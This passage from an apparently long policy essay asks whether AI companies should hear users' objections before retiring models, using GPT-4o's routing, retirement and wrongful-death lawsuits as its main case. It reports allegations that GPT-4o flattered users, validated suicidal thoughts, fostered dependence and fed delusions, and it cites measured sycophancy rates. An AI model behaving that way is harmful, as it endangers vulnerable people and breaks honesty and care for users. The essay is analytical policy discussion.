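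Subscribers could not turn the routing off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted one who complained of "silent overrides" and thought the menu of models no longer offered a real choice. About 8 percent of the interpretable posts in Wu's collection were mainly about routing, safety settings and similar interventions.

The router probably switched some of these users away from their chosen model without good reason, because even an accurate router produces many false alarms when it looks for something rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the router flags 90 percent of these people and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else (both figures are invented). For every 100,000 users, it would flag 135 correctly and about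 2,000 by mistake, so roughly 94 percent of its alarms would be false.

That could still be worthwhile. A false alarm gives a novelist a less warm answer in the middle of a sad scene, whereas a missed warning could lead to a death. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a reply to a complaint about GPT-4o's storytelling argued that people had used those stories to encourage dangerous delusions. The storytelling may have got worse, as the complaint said, and people may also have used it in the way the reply described.

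OpenAI did not need to hear from the novelists before it switched the router on, but it could have learned from them afterwards where the router was too sensitive. The same thread quotes OpenAI's description of a note, "Used GPT-5", that can appear under a rerouted answer. A visible note addresses the complaint about secrecy without weakening the safeguard, and users could have asked for one at a hearing in the first week.

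### What the lawsuits allege, and where they stand

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. According to a summary by their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that over months of conversations GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. If the allegations are true, the model had the fault before the update, and undoing the update could not have removed it.

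Seven more suits followed in November, claiming that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (also reported by Fortune).

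At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 such cases to proceed together, although one plaintiffs' lawyer objected (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases in the group. The parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families cannot use strict product liability, which does not require proof that the company was careless. In April, a federal judge let a separate case about the Connecticut deaths go ahead without waiting for the state courts (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

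Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states also treat some models' flattery as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

No court has decided whether GPT-4o caused any of these deaths, but the lawsuits already affect how a hearing would work. If a panel made OpenAI keep a model for two months and someone died in the sixth week, the company would argue that the panel was responsible, and the family might have nobody to sue. Any process that can delay a replacement therefore needs a rule for who is liable during the delay. Reviewing the decision after the replacement mostly avoids this problem.

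### Did bringing GPT-4o back prolong the harm?

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, its tests for the GPT-5 launch had already shown that GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers about 14.5 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the main version of GPT-5. In October, OpenAI had clinicians compare GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5 on difficult mental-health conversations. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the newer model, depending on the subject. Subscribers who went back to GPT-4o were therefore using a model that OpenAI rated as worse for people in a crisis.

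At least one family blames GPT-4o for a death after OpenAI restored the model. Austin Gordon, a Colorado man, died around the beginning of November 2025, nearly three months after the restoration. His mother sued in January 2026 and alleges that GPT-4o coached him towards suicide. The Connecticut deaths are not evidence of the restoration's effects, because the police found the bodies on 5 August, two days before OpenAI first removed the model.

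Other evidence suggests that replacing GPT-4o may not have made users safer. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and the first version of GPT-5. It judged 53 percent of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43 percent of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and that the tests came before its October improvements. Those are fair points about ChatGPT in October, but they are weaker evidence that users were safer on GPT-5 in August.

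Restoring GPT-4o probably prolonged some harm, at least from October on, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much. No published study compares people who returned to GPT-4o with similar people who stayed on GPT-5. From September, the router also sent some of the riskiest messages from GPT-4o users to GPT-5. OpenAI could make a rough comparison from its own records, although the people who went back may have been more vulnerable to begin with.

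Users had no formal process in August, but public pressure still brought the model back for six months. Any delay a hearing might cause to safety improvements should be judged against that. A 60-day hearing would at least have required somebody to compare the test results with the complaints.

### Was the 2026 retirement a safety decision?

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o in February 2026 because usage was low and its successors were better. But people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that, in internal meetings, officials said they were dropping the model partly because they had found its potential for harm hard to contain. Altman had hinted at this the previous October, when he told users on a livestream that GPT-4o was harming some people in ways they did not want.

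OpenAI did not treat the danger as an emergency, though. It gave subscribers 15 days' notice and left the model available to developers. Most likely, a long-standing safety concern made a little-used model even less attractive to keep, and the usage figure was easier to defend in public.

The lawsuits may have given OpenAI another reason to say little. California law normally stops plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection does not cover strict liability, which is one of the families' main claims. If OpenAI had announced that it was retiring GPT-4o because the model was dangerous, the families could have tried to use that announcement as evidence. This is a guess about OpenAI's motives, but any company facing such suits would have the same incentive.

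If safety was part of the reason for retiring the model, OpenAI had known about the problem for months. It could have held a 60-day hearing in the autumn of 2025 and still retired the model on the same day in February. A company that has taken half a year to decide can't fairly argue that hearing users' objections would take too long.

### The arithmetic of a 60-day delay

The expected harm from a delay is a simple product:

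*H* = *N* × *p* × *s* × *d*

*N* is the number of people who use the model on an average day, *p* is the old model's rate of harmful events per user per day minus the new model's, *s* is the severity of each event and *d* is the length of the delay in days. *p* is a difference because only the harm that the replacement would prevent should count. If the new model's rate is higher, *p* is negative and the delay reduces harm.

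*W* is the harm from an abrupt withdrawal that a slower process would avoid, and it counts in favor of a hearing. The distress after Replika's overnight change suggests that this harm can be substantial. A hearing could reduce it by giving people time to prepare, or by leading to a gentler way of making the change.

The three cases below all set *s* to 1 for one serious injury, such as a psychiatric emergency, so that they can be compared. All the numbers are invented except the range of GPT-4o's daily users, which was worked out earlier from OpenAI's 0.1 percent figure.

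| | Flattering update, April 2025 | Ordinary retirement of an API model | GPT-4o, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users (*N*) | 200 million | 100,000 | 114,000 to 800,000 |
| Extra serious harms per user per day (*p*) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Extra serious harms in 60 days (*H*) | 1,200 | 0.006 | Less than 1 to 480 |

Holding a hearing before the April reversal would have been impossible to justify. At these rates, the update would injure 20 people a day, or about 100 in the five days OpenAI took to undo it and 1,200 during a 60-day delay. *W* would be close to zero, because nobody had built much on a four-day-old model and everyone was going back to the version they had used the week before. Even if the true rate were a tenth of this, 120 people would have been seriously injured during the delay, and the hearing would have protected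 almost nothing.

The ordinary retirement is just as easy to decide. The old and new models are about equally safe, so a delay would injure almost nobody. If keeping a model available costs $1 million a month, the figure invented earlier, 60 more days would cost about $2 million. OpenAI could avoid even that cost, because it usually gives developers six months' notice before it retires a model like this. A hearing could begin when the notice goes out and finish four months before the shutdown, so *d* would be zero.

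GPT-4o's final retirement is the hard case. The people still choosing the model in 2026 may have been much more vulnerable than the average user, and the answer depends almost entirely on how much more. If losing it with two weeks' warning caused a serious crisis for one daily user in 10,000, *W* would be between 11 and 80, well inside the range for *H*. Only OpenAI had the data that could narrow down *p* and settle the argument.

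A company can also lower *p* while a hearing goes on. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the harm by changing the system prompt before it had restored the old version. It could similarly have closed GPT-4o to new users, routed conversations about suicide elsewhere and then taken 60 days to decide about the rest. Such measures won't work when the company cannot isolate the danger from the rest of the model.

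### Acting first and hearing objections later

Other fields have had to solve this problem, and they mostly do it by letting officials act at once and hearing objections afterwards.

| Power | Trigger | Time limit | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good cause" rule by a US agency | Public comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest | Usually none | A court can cancel the rule; the agency may invite comments |
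| Emergency airworthiness directive (US) | An unsafe condition in a type of aircraft that needs immediate action | Usually none; it lasts until the regulator changes it | Public comments; owners can propose another way to comply |
| Immediate suspension of a drug (US) | An imminent hazard to public health | Until the proceeding ends | A fast-tracked hearing for the manufacturer |
| Urgent suspension of a drug (EU) | Urgent need to protect public health | Until a definitive decision | An expert committee recommends what to do within 60 days |

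The power to ground aircraft is the fastest of these. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded about 171 aircraft of that type, and on 24 January it approved an inspection that let them fly again. Airlines lost a great deal of money, but nobody seriously proposed that they should have had a hearing before the grounding.

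A quick fix can also be inadequate. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA took less than ten days to issue an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its nose down. The FAA left the planes in service, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people. Those who later review an emergency measure should therefore consider whether it did enough, as well as whether it went too far.

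When the FAA revokes an American pilot's licence with immediate effect, the pilot has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is really an emergency. The Board has five days to answer that question, and 60 days in all to decide whether the revocation was right. An AI company could face the same two questions when it replaces a model. A reviewer might agree that the model had a dangerous fault but find that there was no emergency, because the company had known about the fault since the spring.

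An emergency suspension of a drug under American law can still give patients time to change treatment. In July 1977 Joseph Califano, the US health secretary, suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that sometimes caused a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He considered how severe and how likely the harm would be during an ordinary proceeding, whether that proceeding would probably end in withdrawal anyway, and whether a narrower measure would work. Because stopping suddenly could also endanger patients, he gave them and their doctors about 90 days to change treatment. Doctors and patients who wanted to keep the drug sued, but the judge in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) refused to block the suspension. GPT-4o's subscribers had 15 days to switch models, although no one had declared an emergency.

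### How often emergencies become routine

Agencies appear to overuse the good cause exception, which is the easiest one for them to claim. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined rules issued between 2003 and 2010. It found that agencies had published about 35 percent of their major rules without first proposing them for comment. In its sample, agencies relied on good cause for 77 percent of such rules. Together, these figures suggest that roughly a quarter of major rules skipped the usual comment period on this ground.

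Agencies had good excuses for some of those rules, such as a deadline that Congress had set. The system failed most clearly in the later review. Agencies had asked the public to comment on 77 major rules in the sample after the rules were final, but had never responded to the comments on 26 of them. One of the 26, about health insurance for people with existing illnesses, had drawn more than 4,600 comments. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule, so the comments they ignored probably had some value.

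Courts catch a few of the abuses. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency used the exception to let makers of diesel engines pay a penalty and keep selling engines that broke its pollution limit. Only one company, Navistar, needed that option. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012) the D.C. Circuit cancelled the rule because one manufacturer's difficulties were not an emergency for the public. Navistar's rivals, which had lawyers and a lot of money at stake, brought that case. A few thousand chatbot users would find it harder to sue.

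By contrast, the American government seems to have used its power to suspend a drug immediately only once, against phenformin. This is partly because companies usually withdraw a dangerous drug when the FDA asks. The secretary of health must also make the decision personally and defend it at a hearing, which may discourage suspensions even when they are justified. An emergency exception for AI models should therefore be easy to invoke but require an explanation.

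### Safety exceptions that no outsider checks

OpenAI has written itself an exception for "safety or compliance concerns", and Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement" with shortened notice if a model has compliance or security issues. Neither policy requires the company to describe the concern or explain why it is urgent, and neither provides for anyone outside the company to review the evidence later.

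"Compliance" is an especially vague word. It could cover a court order that takes effect tomorrow or a new law that the company has known about for two years. If nobody reviews how a company uses an exception, the company may not even need to invoke it. OpenAI did not cite its exception when it gave developers half the promised notice for GPT-4.1. An American agency that skipped public comment without citing an exception would risk having a court strike down its rule, because it has to state its good cause for doing so when it issues the rule.

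Users reasonably worry that companies will use "safety" as a pretext for retiring models. Retiring a model saves money, and few people want to argue for keeping a dangerous one. If citing safety freed companies from the duty to hear users, they would have a reason to cite it for every retirement. Companies can also fail to cite safety when it is a reason, as the GPT-4o case shows. Users spent the two weeks before that retirement disputing a usage figure, while the people making the decision were apparently also discussing harm.

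Companies reasonably worry that explaining a safety fix can reveal the weakness. Suppose a company finds that a certain style of prompt makes a model write working attacks on hospital computers. If it published that as its reason for suddenly retiring the model, attackers would know what to try on every similar model still in service, including the company's own. Security researchers handle this problem by telling the maker first and publishing the details later, often after 90 days.

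The argument for secrecy is strong for faults that involve weapons or hacking, but weak for most of the harm that people blame on GPT-4o. Users don't need a secret technique to get a model to flatter them, and a public warning that a model tends to agree with delusions would help users and their families protect themselves. OpenAI explained the April 2025 update in detail within a week without giving attackers anything useful.

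A confidential reviewer could address both worries. The company would retire or change the model immediately, publish a short general reason and give the reviewer the evidence within a few days. The reviewer could ask Califano's questions, especially whether a narrower measure would have worked and what would happen to people who had to suddenly stop using the model. The company could publish a full explanation once it was safe to do so. Users would have to trust the reviewer's judgment of evidence they hadn't seen, and they may not want to if the company pays the reviewer.

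The reviewer would need to judge the decision on what the company knew at the time, because some alarms will turn out to be false. If a company gets into trouble for every precaution that proves unnecessary, it will wait for more proof next time, and the review will cause the delay it was supposed to avoid. If the company's claim of emergency was unjustified rather than an honest mistake, the sensible penalty is to make it give users what they would otherwise have had, such as the missing months of notice.

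### When the replacement has faults of its own

The argument about delay holds only if the new model is safer. The April 2025 update was worse than the version it replaced. The charity's test of GPT-5 also suggested that a newer model can be worse, though the gap was modest and the method disputed.

One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His father's complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and failed to end them or call for help when he asked in late March whether he should kill himself. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, expects the case to join the others in San Francisco. If the allegations are true, retiring GPT-4o did not remove the danger, because a newer model posed some of it too.

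Users can notice such faults before the company does. OpenAI admitted in its account of the April update that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it find problems. The tests it used to decide whether to launch did not include one for sycophancy, so it had no score that could have revealed the problem. It promised to add such a test, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early and report back.

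Volunteers who sign up for early access are likely to be enthusiasts, and OpenAI's trial users had liked the flattering version. People who use the old model every day for a specific task are best placed to notice if the new one does it worse. A counsellor who has tested how GPT-4o answers a frightened teenager could send the same messages to its successor and report within an hour if the answers were worse. Users attached to the old model have a motive to find fault with its replacement, but a reviewer can check such a specific report by sending the messages again.
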